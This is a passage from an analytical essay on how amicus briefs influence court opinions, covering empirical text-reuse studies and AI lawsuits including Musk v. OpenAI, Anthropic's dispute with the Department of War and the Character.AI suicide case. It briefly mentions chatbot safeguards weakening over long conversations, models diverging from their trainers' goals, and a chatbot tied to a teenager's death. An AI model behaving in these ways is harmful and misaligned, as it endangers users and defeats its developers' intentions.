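A filer who improved everything within its control by one standard deviation could expect the share of the opinion that matches its brief to rise from 1.8% to 4.5%, or by about 300 words. But the biggest gains come from making the brief longer and repeating more of the party's brief, and both would increase the number of matches even if no justice read the filer's brief. A longer brief contains more strings that could match.

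### Why repeated arguments do better

The Supreme Court's rules tell amici to offer something the parties have not. In *Amicus Curiae and the Role of Information at the Supreme Court*, Spriggs and Wahlbeck (1997) tested whether doing so makes the justices more likely to adopt a brief's arguments. They read every party and amicus brief filed in the argued cases of the 1992 term, comparing arguments rather than wording. Amici often made arguments that the party they supported had not, though they also commonly repeated that party's arguments. The Court was much less likely to adopt arguments from briefs that offered only new ones, even after the researchers controlled for other explanations.

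Hazelton, Hinkle and Spriggs (2019), in *The Influence of Unique Information in Briefs on Supreme Court Opinion Content*, followed up Spriggs's earlier work with far more data, analysing over 12,000 party and amicus briefs from 1988 to 2005. They measured how much of the information in each brief also appeared in the other briefs and the lower courts' opinions, and found that shared information was more likely to reach the majority opinion. Hazelton and Hinkle, in *What Social Science Can Teach Us Regarding Briefing*, found the same pattern in over 26,000 briefs from 1984 to 2015. Amicus briefs with fewer unique words and citations had more effect on opinions.

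These studies agree with one another and with the 2015 study, although they use different methods. They are not fully independent, because some of their periods overlap and they cover some of the same cases. Their results conflict with what judges and clerks say they want.

Collins, Corley and Hamner explain the pattern with psychological research showing that people find a statement more believable when they have encountered it before. Hazelton, Hinkle and Spriggs suggest that the justices may also take repetition as a sign that many groups agree, or that an argument is good.

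But the pattern could exist even if the justices read no amicus briefs. Lawyers for the parties choose their best arguments first, so the ones left for an amicus are weaker on average. The party gave up some of these in a lower court, and the justices may feel they should not consider them. When an amicus repeats a sentence from the party's brief and the sentence appears in the opinion, the software counts a match for the amicus even if the justice took it from the party's brief. Since justices take more wording from the parties' briefs than from amicus briefs, an amicus who copies the party will match the opinion fairly well.

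Amici may also write what they expect the Court to say. *Friends with Motives* (Sim, Routledge and Smith, 2016) models each opinion as a mixture of topics from the justices, the parties' briefs and the amicus briefs. Adding the assumption that amici try to match the opinion they expect improved the model's predictions of opinions it had not seen. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely phrases it is choosing between at each point, fell from about 2,450 to 2,070. This doesn't prove that amici write that way, but a lawyer who has studied a justice's earlier opinions could probably predict some of the next one. A brief based on that prediction would resemble the opinion without having influenced it.

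The share of arguments that justices adopt is therefore a poor measure of how much difference briefs make. Suppose the justices adopt 40 of every 100 arguments that a party and an amicus both make, but would have adopted 38 of them without the amicus. Of every 100 arguments that come from an amicus alone, they adopt only five, one of which they would have thought of themselves. The shared arguments succeed eight times as often, but per 100 arguments of each kind, amici change two opinions by repeating a party's arguments and four by introducing new ones. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows how new arguments could matter greatly in *Teague* and *Trump v. Illinois* even though they usually fail.

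### Introducing an unfamiliar argument about AI

An argument about AI risk that neither party has made will probably fail, but a safety-focused organisation can improve the argument's chances by connecting it to one the court already has to decide. Spriggs and Wahlbeck's finding concerns briefs that offer only new arguments, so it does not count against a brief that adds to a party's argument. For instance, if a family argues that a safer chatbot design was feasible, an amicus could explain that a model's safeguards may weaken over a long conversation, so a company that tested only short ones learned little about how safe its design was. The judge would then need that fact to decide a question the family had already raised.

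The organisation can also try to get its argument into other documents before the judge writes the opinion. In the 2015 study, repeating the party's brief was associated with a much larger gain than repeating other amici's briefs. The way the software counts matches may explain part of the difference, but the finding is another reason to persuade a party to adopt the argument, as Illinois did with Lederman's. One paragraph in the party's brief probably helps more than similar briefs from several other groups.

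It still makes little sense to file a brief that is mostly repetition. A judge who shares Posner's views could refuse it, and Collins, Corley and Hamner warn that their data include no fully repetitive briefs. Some overlap with the party's brief helps the judge see why the filing is relevant, but the reason to file is still the new material.

Hazelton and Hinkle also found that briefs with less emotional language had more influence on opinions. The side that used more technical language had more influence too, as did the side that wrote more about the future, though writing about the future did not make a side more likely to win. This is mildly encouraging for groups that want to explain technical risks, since a brief that estimates how often a safeguard fails, and what happens when it does, should do better than one that mainly expresses alarm. But the researchers identified technical language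 by counting parentheticals and words about quantity and causation, and writing about the future by verb tense. Their results can't show whether the justices understood the technical claims or checked them.

A brief may have more influence on an opinion if an experienced lawyer writes it, though the evidence is mixed. According to the University at Buffalo's *What influences the Supreme Court?* (2022), Hazelton and Hinkle found that opinions borrow more from briefs by experienced attorneys. Spriggs and Wahlbeck found no such relationship when they looked at arguments in amicus briefs, perhaps because they studied only one term.

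### What a citation adds

When a justice cites a brief, readers don't have to guess whether the wording came from another source. But justices choose which sources to cite, and may cite a brief because it looks authoritative.

Canelo (2021), in *Supreme Court justices are more likely to borrow language*, compared how justices cite briefs with how they borrow wording from them without acknowledgment. In 300 randomly chosen cases from the 1988 to 2008 terms, justices borrowed more wording from groups whose ideology was close to their own. In a separate sample of more than 500 cases, justices were no more likely to cite groups they agreed with, and they were less likely to cite the most ideological groups. Canelo suggests that justices act on their ideology when readers are unlikely to notice, but protect the Court's reputation when they choose whom to cite.

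That is plausible, but justices and groups with similar politics also tend to use the same vocabulary and quote the same precedents. A conservative justice and a conservative legal group might describe a gun law in similar words even if neither had read the other. This objection applies less to the finding on citations, which gives safety-focused organisations a practical reason to avoid a strong partisan identity.

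Collins, Corley and Hamner found that Clarence Thomas's majority opinions matched amicus briefs more closely than any other justice's, at an average of 4.4% per brief. Yet his rate of citing amicus briefs was only 25% from 2010 to 2015, compared with 45% for Sonia Sotomayor, according to figures that Sim and colleagues reproduce. The two sets of figures cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but counting citations alone could badly underestimate how much some justices use briefs.

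*Amicus Citations in OT 2022 and 2023* (Above the Law, 2024) notes that lawyers and their employers value citations partly because they can advertise them. Citation totals can mislead, however, because the article's method counts three citations when three justices cite the same brief in separate opinions, whatever each justice thought of it, but only one when a justice relies on a brief throughout a single opinion.

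The 103 scholars' briefs that Feldman found amount to about ten a term. More than 2,300 scholars signed them, 838 of them in *Dobbs* alone. Feldman reports in *How academic briefs shape Supreme Court decisions* (2026) that 28 people signed at least three of the cited briefs. Darrell Miller, a law professor who wrote mainly about the Second Amendment, signed the most, with five, so specialising may help scholars as it helped the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation. Twenty of the briefs dealt with general constitutional questions and 11 with the First Amendment. The most common fields outside law were economics and history, with seven briefs each. The list also includes psychology, linguistics and public health, but not computer science.

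That absence may not mean much, because Feldman searched for briefs that mentioned scholars or professors and warns that he may have missed some with other titles. A brief from "83 Computer Scientists" might not have appeared even if a justice had cited it. His data also include only the briefs that justices cited, not all those filed, so we can't tell from them whether Harvard professors, who appear often, write more convincing briefs or just more of them.

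### Dissents and concurrences

Justices who do not write the majority opinion can join it or write separately. They write a dissent if they disagree with the result and a concurrence if they accept it, possibly for different reasons. Separate opinions do not bind lower courts, but a later majority can adopt them. The rule in *Teague*, for example, came from separate opinions that Justice Harlan had written about twenty years earlier.

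In *The Downstream Effects of Certiorari* (2025), Abi-Hassan, Box-Steffensmeier and Christenson studied when justices write or join separate opinions. They used cases from the 1986 to 1993 terms because Justice Harry Blackmun's papers record how each justice voted on whether to hear those cases. Justices who were not writing for the majority wrote or joined a separate opinion about 35% of the time.

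They were more likely to do so when a case had more amicus briefs. Going from no briefs to 50 raised the probability by about 30 percentage points. The average case had only two or three briefs, though, and the coefficients imply that one more adds about half a percentage point. The probability also rose by about five percentage points when the filers came from a wider range of industries and fields. The filers' prominence had no statistically significant effect.

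Abi-Hassan and colleagues think that a diverse group of amici shows the justices how many people a ruling will affect, and that some justices respond by explaining themselves further. Alternatively, difficult cases may attract both diverse amici and disagreement among the justices. The researchers controlled for newspaper coverage, legal complexity and the justices' ideological differences, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. They did not compare the separate opinions with the briefs, so the results do not show whether the justices used anything the amici wrote.

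Even if briefs cause more separate opinions, that isn't always good for the groups that file them. A concurrence can limit how far later courts take a ruling a group likes. But when a group's side loses, a dissent that explains a risk clearly may be the best result available, because lawyers can use it when the question comes up again.

### When later courts repeat an amicus's words

Wording from a brief is most likely to shape doctrine if the Supreme Court uses it and other courts then repeat it. Huang and Roemheld (2016), in *Constitutional Precedent of Amicus Briefs*, a student project at Stanford, looked for examples in the 2007 to 2011 terms. They compared 3,196 amicus briefs with the majority opinions in the same cases and found 21,361 matches of at least ten words. They then searched a legal database and kept only the 944 phrases that no court had used before the Supreme Court's opinion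 and at least one court had used afterwards.

They checked 100 of these by hand. Among the 50 that later courts repeated most, only one seemed to be a real case of an amicus introducing the wording. Most of the others were older legal phrases that the database search had missed because of small differences in wording. Among 50 chosen at random from the rest, six seemed real. If that sample is representative, the full set contains about 110 real cases, but a sample this small is consistent with anything from about 40 to 220.

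The most widely repeated example comes from *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Court refused to let six women sue on behalf of about 1.5 million female employees. In a brief supporting Wal-Mart, the chip maker Intel quoted a law professor's article on when a group of people can seek a single court order. Justice Scalia quoted the same passage, and by 2016 it had appeared in another 108 cases. Intel may have brought the article to his attention, but he might also have found it in the parties' main briefs, because Huang and Roemheld describe checking for such wording only in the documents asking the Court to hear the case. All nine justices agreed with that part of his opinion, so the quotation probably didn't change the rule.

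Only one of the seven examples was in an amicus's own words. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the Court held that a judge should have stepped aside from a case because one side had spent $3 million to help elect him. The majority quoted a brief by the Conference of Chief Justices, an organisation of the heads of state courts, and courts repeated the quotation in nine later cases. Few other amici could speak about public trust in judges with the same authority.

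*Padilla v. Kentucky* (2010) is on the list too, because the majority quoted a brief by Elena Kagan, then Solicitor General. She had argued that defence lawyers violate the Constitution if they give clients wrong advice about deportation, but not if they give no advice. The majority reused text from her brief but rejected this distinction and adopted a different rule.

### When a brief changes the rule

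Collins, Corley and Hamner show how their software works using *Clackamas Gastroenterology v. Wells* (2003), in which the Court had to decide whether four doctors who owned a clinic also counted as its employees. The federal disability discrimination law applies only to employers with at least 15 employees. The government argued in its amicus brief that owners who run the business independently are not employees, but those under the firm's control are. The majority quoted this test and largely adopted the government's approach. The agency that enforces the law had already published that approach as guidance, so it did not originate in the brief.

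A text-reuse program would find almost no sign of the ACLU's influence on *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), because the key request in its amicus brief was a single paragraph, with few words to match. Police had searched Dollree Mapp's house illegally and found obscene material, and the parties argued mainly about whether Ohio could punish her for having it. The ACLU's paragraph asked the Court to stop state prosecutors from using illegally seized evidence. The Court did so, which changed criminal trials across the country. The ACLU probably doesn't deserve all the credit, since Justice William Douglas had wanted the rule since 1949, though Spriggs and Wahlbeck note that some scholars give it all the credit.

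To show that a brief changed a rule, a researcher has to find the rule in the brief, check that the parties and the lower courts had not already proposed it, and establish that the Court needed it to decide the case. Software can help with the first two steps if the judge kept the original wording. The third step requires reading the opinion, because a program cannot tell a holding from a remark in the background section.

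The same distinction applies to AI cases. A safety group helps to change the law if the judge adopts its test for when a developer must guard against misuse and uses that test to decide the case. If the judge only quotes the group's description of how chatbots work before dismissing the case for lack of evidence, the group has contributed wording but the law stays the same. A group that wants its test adopted should state it in a sentence or two that a judge could use, and apply it to the facts of the case.

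## Whether courts accept claims about AI from people outside the case

Judges may take general facts about AI from an amicus brief, but the parties normally have to prove the facts of their own case. Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge accept a case fact without proof only if nobody could reasonably dispute it, and it entitles the parties to be heard on the question. The rule does not cover general facts, which its drafters left judges free to look for wherever they chose, because a judge predicting a legal rule's effects cannot hold a trial on the general facts involved.

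Some claims about AI are hard to classify as general or specific. "Language models sometimes do things their developers did not intend" is clearly general. "Claude is not reliable enough to run an autonomous weapon" sounds general but concerns one company's product at one stage of its development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, spoke only of what "today's technology" can safely do. A better model could make his claim false within a year, but a court opinion that relied on it would still stand.

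### Facts that nobody cross-examines

Allison Orr Larsen's *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (2014) is the best-known criticism of courts taking facts from amicus briefs. Larsen looked at cases from 2008 to 2013 in which Supreme Court justices cited an amicus brief for a claim about how the world works. These claims usually reach the Court long after the trial, so lawyers can't cross-examine anyone about them, and the other side has little room to answer them in its own brief. Some of the briefs relied on blog posts or emails, and some on research the filer had paid for.

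One of Larsen's examples is *NASA v. Nelson* (2011). Contract workers at a NASA laboratory objected to background checks that asked about drug treatment. Justice Alito, writing for the Court, rejected their challenge partly because private employers commonly use such checks. He cited an amicus brief from industry groups for the claim that more than 88% of American companies do so. The brief gave no source, and Larsen called the number's origin a mystery.

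She did not show that the figure was wrong, and the workers would probably have lost without it, since no justice voted for them. The mistake was to put an untraceable number in a Supreme Court opinion. At a trial, the workers' lawyer would have asked the witness where the number came from, and the employer's case would have suffered if the witness couldn't answer. Nobody noticed the problem with the footnote until a law professor looked it up.

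Cross-examination also has limits, because parties pay their expert witnesses and a judge who can't follow the science may not be able to tell which expert was more credible. Larsen was also writing about the Supreme Court, which hears cases long after the evidence has closed. In a trial court, the parties can still answer a doubtful claim with evidence, though they have a reason to do so only if the claim hurts their case.

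### Two briefs about OpenAI

In *Musk v. OpenAI*, a trial judge had to deal with two briefs, one about general consequences and the other about the facts of the case. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a charity, sued in 2024 and asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in northern California, for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI safety laws, filed a brief supporting him in December 2024.

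Encode argued that the change would be bad for the public, without claiming to know what had happened inside OpenAI. The charity's directors had a duty to humanity, whereas the directors of the new company would also have to consider its shareholders. The charity's board would lose its power to cancel investors' equity if safety required it.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief and, in March 2025, denied the injunction. Encode had addressed whether an injunction would serve the public interest, but the judge's reason for denying it was that Musk had not shown he was likely to win the lawsuit. She could therefore have agreed with Encode's whole brief and still reached the same result. She did offer an early trial, partly because of the public interest at stake. If Encode influenced any of the ruling, it was probably that offer, but she would likely have recognized the public's interest in who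 controls OpenAI without the brief.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to file a brief. They wanted to tell Judge Gonzalez Rogers what OpenAI's leaders had told staff and recruits about the charity's control of the company. She refused the brief because it offered factual assertions.

Accepting the brief from the group that knew less about OpenAI makes sense because what managers told their staff is a fact in the case, and anyone who heard it is a potential witness. A brief would have put the employees' memories before the judge without an oath or a chance for OpenAI's lawyers to question them. Musk's lawyers could still call the employees to testify, or file their declarations, which are written statements made under penalty of perjury. For people who leave an AI company with something important to say about it,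 talking to a party's lawyers is usually a better first step than seeking an amicus brief.

In 2025 OpenAI served Encode with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, that asked about its links to Musk, not its reasoning. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that Musk had not funded the group and that OpenAI had also asked for its messages about a California AI bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode's support for Musk raised fair questions about who was funding it. A small organisation that files a brief in a bitter lawsuit should budget for answering such a demand.

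### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic's contract terms barred the US military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree, and Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

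In response, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had invoked two different supply-chain laws, as Lawfare explains.

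Judge Rita Lin, who was assigned the San Francisco case, was open to outside briefs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (2026) admitted five briefs and let anyone else file one on the preliminary injunction without first asking permission. Anthropic's supporters had until 13 March and its opponents until 17 March. Lin also provided for responses to the amici's arguments, which partly answers Larsen's objection, although a few days is not long to investigate a factual claim.

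Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, used amicus briefs in both of her rulings for Anthropic. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued on 26 March, blocked all three measures while the case continued. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, gave Anthropic a final win on most of its claims.

| Order | Who filed | What Lin took from the brief | What she used it for |
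|---|---|---|---|
| March | 37 people who work on AI, including employees of major companies | The measures would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand AI | Chilled speech; public interest |
| March | "Values-led" investors | The measures would deter speech that helps them invest according to their principles | Chilled speech |
| March | Military leaders | The measures would harm military readiness and operational safety | Public interest |
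| March | Small software developers | Sudden, unclear rules would cost them a great deal | Public interest |
| March | Trade associations | Members did not know whether the department would reject products containing code that Claude had written | Background facts |
| August | 38 people who work on AI | The same fear about professional debate | Chilled speech |
| August | Trade associations | Companies had lost contracts and feared that the government might treat them the same way | Chilled speech; background facts |

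### What the quotations did for Anthropic

"Chilled speech" in the table refers to one part of Anthropic's First Amendment claim. A company that accuses the government of retaliation has to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The AI workers, the investors and the trade associations all supported Anthropic on the second point.

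The government did not dispute this point, as Lin recorded in both orders before she turned to the briefs. She also had sworn evidence on it from Anthropic. She would have reached the same conclusion without the briefs. In March she wrote that they "support this conclusion", and in August that they "reinforce" it.

The briefs played a larger part in the court's analysis of the public interest, which a judge must consider before granting a preliminary injunction. Lin wrote in the March order that amici had "credibly described significant harms", and she quoted three groups. But under the precedents she cited, a likely violation of the Constitution already tips this part of the test "decisively" against the government. The only specific harm the government had raised was the danger of keeping a saboteur's model in its national security systems, and that argument failed because the injunction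 left the department free to stop using Claude. Anthropic would almost certainly have won on the public interest even if no amicus had filed.

In August, when Lin explained why Anthropic's injury would continue without a permanent injunction, she referred back to her account of chilled speech, which quotes two of the briefs. She cited no brief when she discussed the public interest.

The briefs therefore changed the opinions more than the result. They led Lin to describe the harm to Anthropic as a problem for a whole profession and a whole industry. That description may help someone who later has to show that punishing one AI company frightens others, though no other court has to follow her.

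Lin also distinguished the amici's rhetoric from the evidence. One brief had called the government's measures "attempted corporate murder". She quoted the phrase in her introduction, then wrote that the measures might not be murder but that "the evidence shows that they would cripple Anthropic".

### Unsworn facts in a section on undisputed facts

Lin's use of the trade associations' brief in August is harder to reconcile with the rule that summary judgment depends on the parties' own evidence. Industry Trade Associations (2026) was filed in June to support Anthropic's motion. Lin quoted its account at length under the heading "The Undisputed Facts", including the claim that companies had already seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". She also cited two sworn declarations, followed by the brief, for the fact that defence contractors had begun to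 reconsider their use of Claude.

Whether particular companies lost particular contracts is a case fact. The associations' account was unsworn, and nobody could ask them which contracts they meant. The OpenAI employees had made similar assertions from first-hand knowledge, and Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept them for filing.

The two judges may differ, but the facts also mattered differently in the two cases. Musk's claim rested largely on what OpenAI's leaders had promised, and OpenAI had every reason to contest the employees' account. In the other case, the government had conceded the point the trade associations supported. A judge risks little by quoting an unsworn statement on an undisputed point, since an appeals court could ignore the statement and still find enough sworn evidence. Amici therefore find it easiest to get a factual claim into an opinion when the claim matters least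 to the case.

Most of the claims Lin quoted were about the filers themselves. AI workers described the debates they might stop having, and developers described their own confusion. The military leaders went further and predicted how the measures would affect the armed forces, but this was a subject within their profession. None of these groups asked her to accept a disputed finding about how AI systems behave.

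The AI workers were also credible because they had no obvious commercial reason to defend Anthropic, a consideration former Supreme Court clerks would recognise. Those who filed a similar brief in Washington were OpenAI and Google employees acting in their personal capacities. Both companies compete with Anthropic, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

### Where the claims about AI came from

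Lin's orders contain a short description of AI risk. She wrote that language models can produce responses that "diverge from the goals of the people that trained them", and that this is more dangerous when a model acts with little human supervision. The description came from a declaration by Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders and its chief science officer, not from an outside safety organisation. In August, Lin repeated it among the undisputed facts.

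The most important technical question in the case was whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after the military had installed it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, wrote in the memo behind the designation that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. On 17 March he swore that the company was reasonably likely to do something of the kind. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, answered under oath that the company had no access to a model once the department had it. He said that an installed model does not change by itself, and that Anthropic can only replace it with a new one, which the department tests first.

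Michael's next declaration, a week later, dropped the claim about interference and discussed only the risk that a future version might contain something harmful. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said he knew of no evidence that Anthropic could alter its products without the department's consent. By the summer, the government was telling Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern". She treated the changing explanation as one sign that the official reasons for the designation were a pretext.

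Each side's witness had to put a specific technical claim in writing, and one of the claims did not hold up. Larsen complains that facts in amicus briefs never go through anything like this. If an outside computer scientist had explained in a brief that developers usually can't access a customer's secure network, the government could have ignored it or said that Anthropic's arrangements were different. Ramasamy's statement described the actual system, so the government had to contradict it or concede the point.

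An outside expert would have faced another obstacle on Anthropic's claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful or unreasoned decisions by federal agencies. Judges deciding these claims normally look only at the documents the agency had when it made its decision. Lin had to explain in a long footnote to the August order why she could consider even Ramasamy's declaration. She admitted it as background on the technology, not as proof that the department had decided wrongly, and added that her conclusion did not depend on it. A judge would have even less reason to rely on an unsworn brief for these claims. Outside experts have more room to contribute on the constitutional claims, where judges can consider evidence from outside the agency's files.

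### The question Lin would not answer

The court did not decide whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, though many people who care about AI risk would have wanted it to. On the first page of the March order, Lin wrote that this "public policy question is not for this Court to answer in this litigation". The department could choose its own AI supplier, as Anthropic agreed, and the case was about whether the government had broken the law by going further.

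Even a good brief on the unreliability of autonomous weapons would therefore not have addressed any question before the court. The same is partly true of ACLU and CDT (2026), a brief filed in the Washington case. In it, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, described how much data the department and other agencies collect and what AI tools could do with it. This could help show that Anthropic was speaking about something important, but it could not lead to a ruling that the surveillance would be unlawful, because nobody had asked for one.

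In August, Lin held that Anthropic had been discussing "the appropriate limits on the government's use of frontier AI technology", a matter of public concern, and that speech on such matters gets the strongest protection under the First Amendment. She relied mainly on Supreme Court precedents on public debate and on Amodei's essays and statements. People who want companies to speak openly about the dangers of their products can use her reasoning whether or not they agree with Anthropic about weapons.

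### The same dispute in Washington

The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists twelve friend-of-the-court briefs filed there in the first eight days, all supporting Anthropic. They came from former service secretaries, retired officers, 149 former judges, and a group of Catholic theologians, among others. Anthropic wanted a stay, which would suspend the designation until the court decided whether it was lawful.

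On 8 April, in the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), the three judges granted all eight pending requests to file amicus briefs, allowing Anthropic's supporters to file, but refused the stay Anthropic had sought.

The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported, and agreed to hear the case quickly. But they gave the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" far less weight than the prospect of a court managing how the military obtains AI during a war. TechNet and three other trade associations had filed a brief with the judges in March, and later said in California that the harm affected "the entire technology industry, not just Anthropic".

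The judges found some facts for themselves. Extracts from the order published in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) show that they doubted how much money Anthropic would lose. They quoted Amodei's own remark that most customers would be unaffected, and they cited an article on the trade news site Digiday about how the company's refusal was bringing it downloads and business deals. Nobody had tested the article's claims by cross-examination either. Judges who want facts from outside the evidence can find them without an amicus, so a rule that kept factual claims out of amicus briefs would solve only part of the problem Larsen describes.

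For the full decision, fifteen briefs supported Anthropic and one, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, supported the government. Fourteen of the fifteen gave a word count, and they totaled about 60,000 words, more than four times the length of Anthropic's own brief. Several groups hardly changed what they had filed in March. The OpenAI and Google employees' brief was 3,282 words both times. Reusing a brief lets a small group appear in several courts with little extra work, but it also adds to the repetition that Posner complained about.

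On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the government. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution, and that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

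Anthropic had about as large an advantage in briefs as the winning side in *Jaffee*, where fourteen briefs faced none, but it lost. This suggests that judges do not simply follow organised opinion. The former service secretaries also had a harder task than the officers in *Grutter*, because they were contradicting the sitting Secretary of War about what the military needed. Judges who are reluctant to overrule him on national security will not readily do so on the word of former officials.

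### Why the two courts are hard to compare

Many of the same kinds of amici filed briefs in both courts, but the results were opposite. Almost everything else about the two cases differed, so we can't conclude from the results that only Lin listened to the amici.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin, alone | Three judges, who split two to one |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the designation under one statute (section 3252) | The designation under another statute (section 4713) |
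| Whose conduct can create a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Early ruling | Preliminary injunction granted, 26 March | Stay refused, 8 April |
| Final ruling | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September |
| Does it bind other courts? | No | Yes, within the D.C. Circuit, unless the full court sets it aside |

Anthropic challenged different measures in the two cases, and that probably mattered a great deal. Lin's reasoning depended on how far the government had gone. She saw no security reason to stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website, or a military contractor from using it for customer service. Those restrictions made the designation look like part of a punishment. The Washington judges were ruling only on the designation, which concerned the department's own systems and suppliers. A court can more easily defend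 that as a decision about whom to trust.

The statutes differ too. Lin thought a supplier that argues openly about its contract did not sound like an "adversary" who might "sabotage" a system. The statute in the Washington case does not require an adversary, so the government had less to prove.

President Trump appointed Katsas and Neomi Rao, who made up the majority, and President Biden appointed Lin. Four judges are too few to separate the influence of their politics from that of their views on national security or the differences in the law.

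The early rulings are the fairest to compare, because they came thirteen days apart and both courts had to weigh harm to the company against the interests of the public and the government. Even then, ruling for Anthropic would have had different consequences in each court. Lin could point out that her injunction did not oblige the department to keep using Claude, while the Washington judges thought a stay would require courts to supervise the military's choice of AI supplier in wartime. The final rulings are harder to compare. A court reviewing an agency's decision asks whether it was lawful and does not weigh the public interest separately, so the final ruling in Washington did not involve the part of the test on which Lin had quoted the most briefs.

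The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The California appeals judges do not have to follow the D.C. Circuit's decision, but they will certainly read it. That decision, which went against fifteen amicus briefs, is the only binding precedent from the dispute so far.

### One fact, opposite uses

Both courts seem to have accepted that nobody can fully see inside a modern AI model or predict everything it will do, but they drew opposite conclusions. Lin reasoned that this was true of every "black box" model, so it could not justify singling out Anthropic. At the May hearing in Washington, Katsas and Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's loss of trust in the company were together enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic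 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

This is awkward for safety-focused organisations, because the unpredictability of AI is one of the things they most want judges to understand. Anthropic's position had the same weakness, because it argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a judge could reasonably take that as a reason for the military to worry about having Claude in its systems at all.

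A group that explains this kind of risk in a brief should therefore also say how the judge should treat it under the statute. In Anthropic's case, that would have meant explaining how an unpredictable model differs from one its maker has sabotaged, and how the department's own tests could detect either problem. Otherwise, the other side's lawyers can accept the whole brief and use it to support their own case.

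## Briefs in cases on chatbot harm, automated hiring and training-data disclosure

The Anthropic cases concerned how the government may treat a supplier, so the rulings could not settle much about who is responsible when an AI system does harm. Three other lawsuits come closer to that question. A mother in Florida sued the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide. A job applicant sued the company whose software had screened his applications. And xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over a law requiring developers to describe their training data. Outsiders filed briefs in all three. The side they supported won rulings in the first two, and an appeals court has yet to decide the third.

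### A chatbot's output and the First Amendment

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*, according to Legal Newsline's description of the lawsuit. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Her claims included product liability and wrongful death.

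Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. *Free speech or culpable conduct*, an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the company's two main free-speech arguments. The first was that courts had consistently thrown out negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, even when the speech had allegedly led a minor to suicide. The second was that users have a First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' output, which a win for Garcia would violate.

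On 31 March 2025, a law clinic at the University of Colorado filed an amicus brief for the youth organisations Design It For Us, Young People's Alliance and Encode, which had supported Musk against OpenAI. Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* lists three arguments. First, a chatbot's output should not count as speech, because the model generates text statistically, without human intent or expressive purpose. Second, copyright law does not protect work that no human made, and the First Amendment should not either. Third, the court could not answer these questions without evidence about how the chatbot works, so it was too early to dismiss the case.

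If courts adopted the first two arguments, a legislature could regulate chatbot output as if it were not speech, and might forbid chatbots to criticise the legislature. The comparison with copyright is also weak. Copyright law identifies who created a work in order to decide who owns it, but the First Amendment protects readers and listeners as well as speakers. The third argument was much narrower, since Conway could accept it without deciding whether chatbots produce speech.

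Conway let most of the case go ahead on 21 May 2025. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by" a language model are speech. According to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage". She agreed with the company that it could assert its users' right to receive the output.

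Conway therefore left the main question open, although some accounts suggest otherwise. Tech Justice Law Project, which helped represent Garcia, wrote that the outputs "are not protected speech" because they lack human intention. The youth groups had argued the same, but Conway did not go that far.

Her ruling on product liability may be more useful to people worried about AI risk. She allowed those claims so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than its ideas or expression. A family could use this distinction to sue over a missing age check, for example, even if a later court decided that everything the chatbot wrote was speech.

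### What Conway took from Justice Barrett

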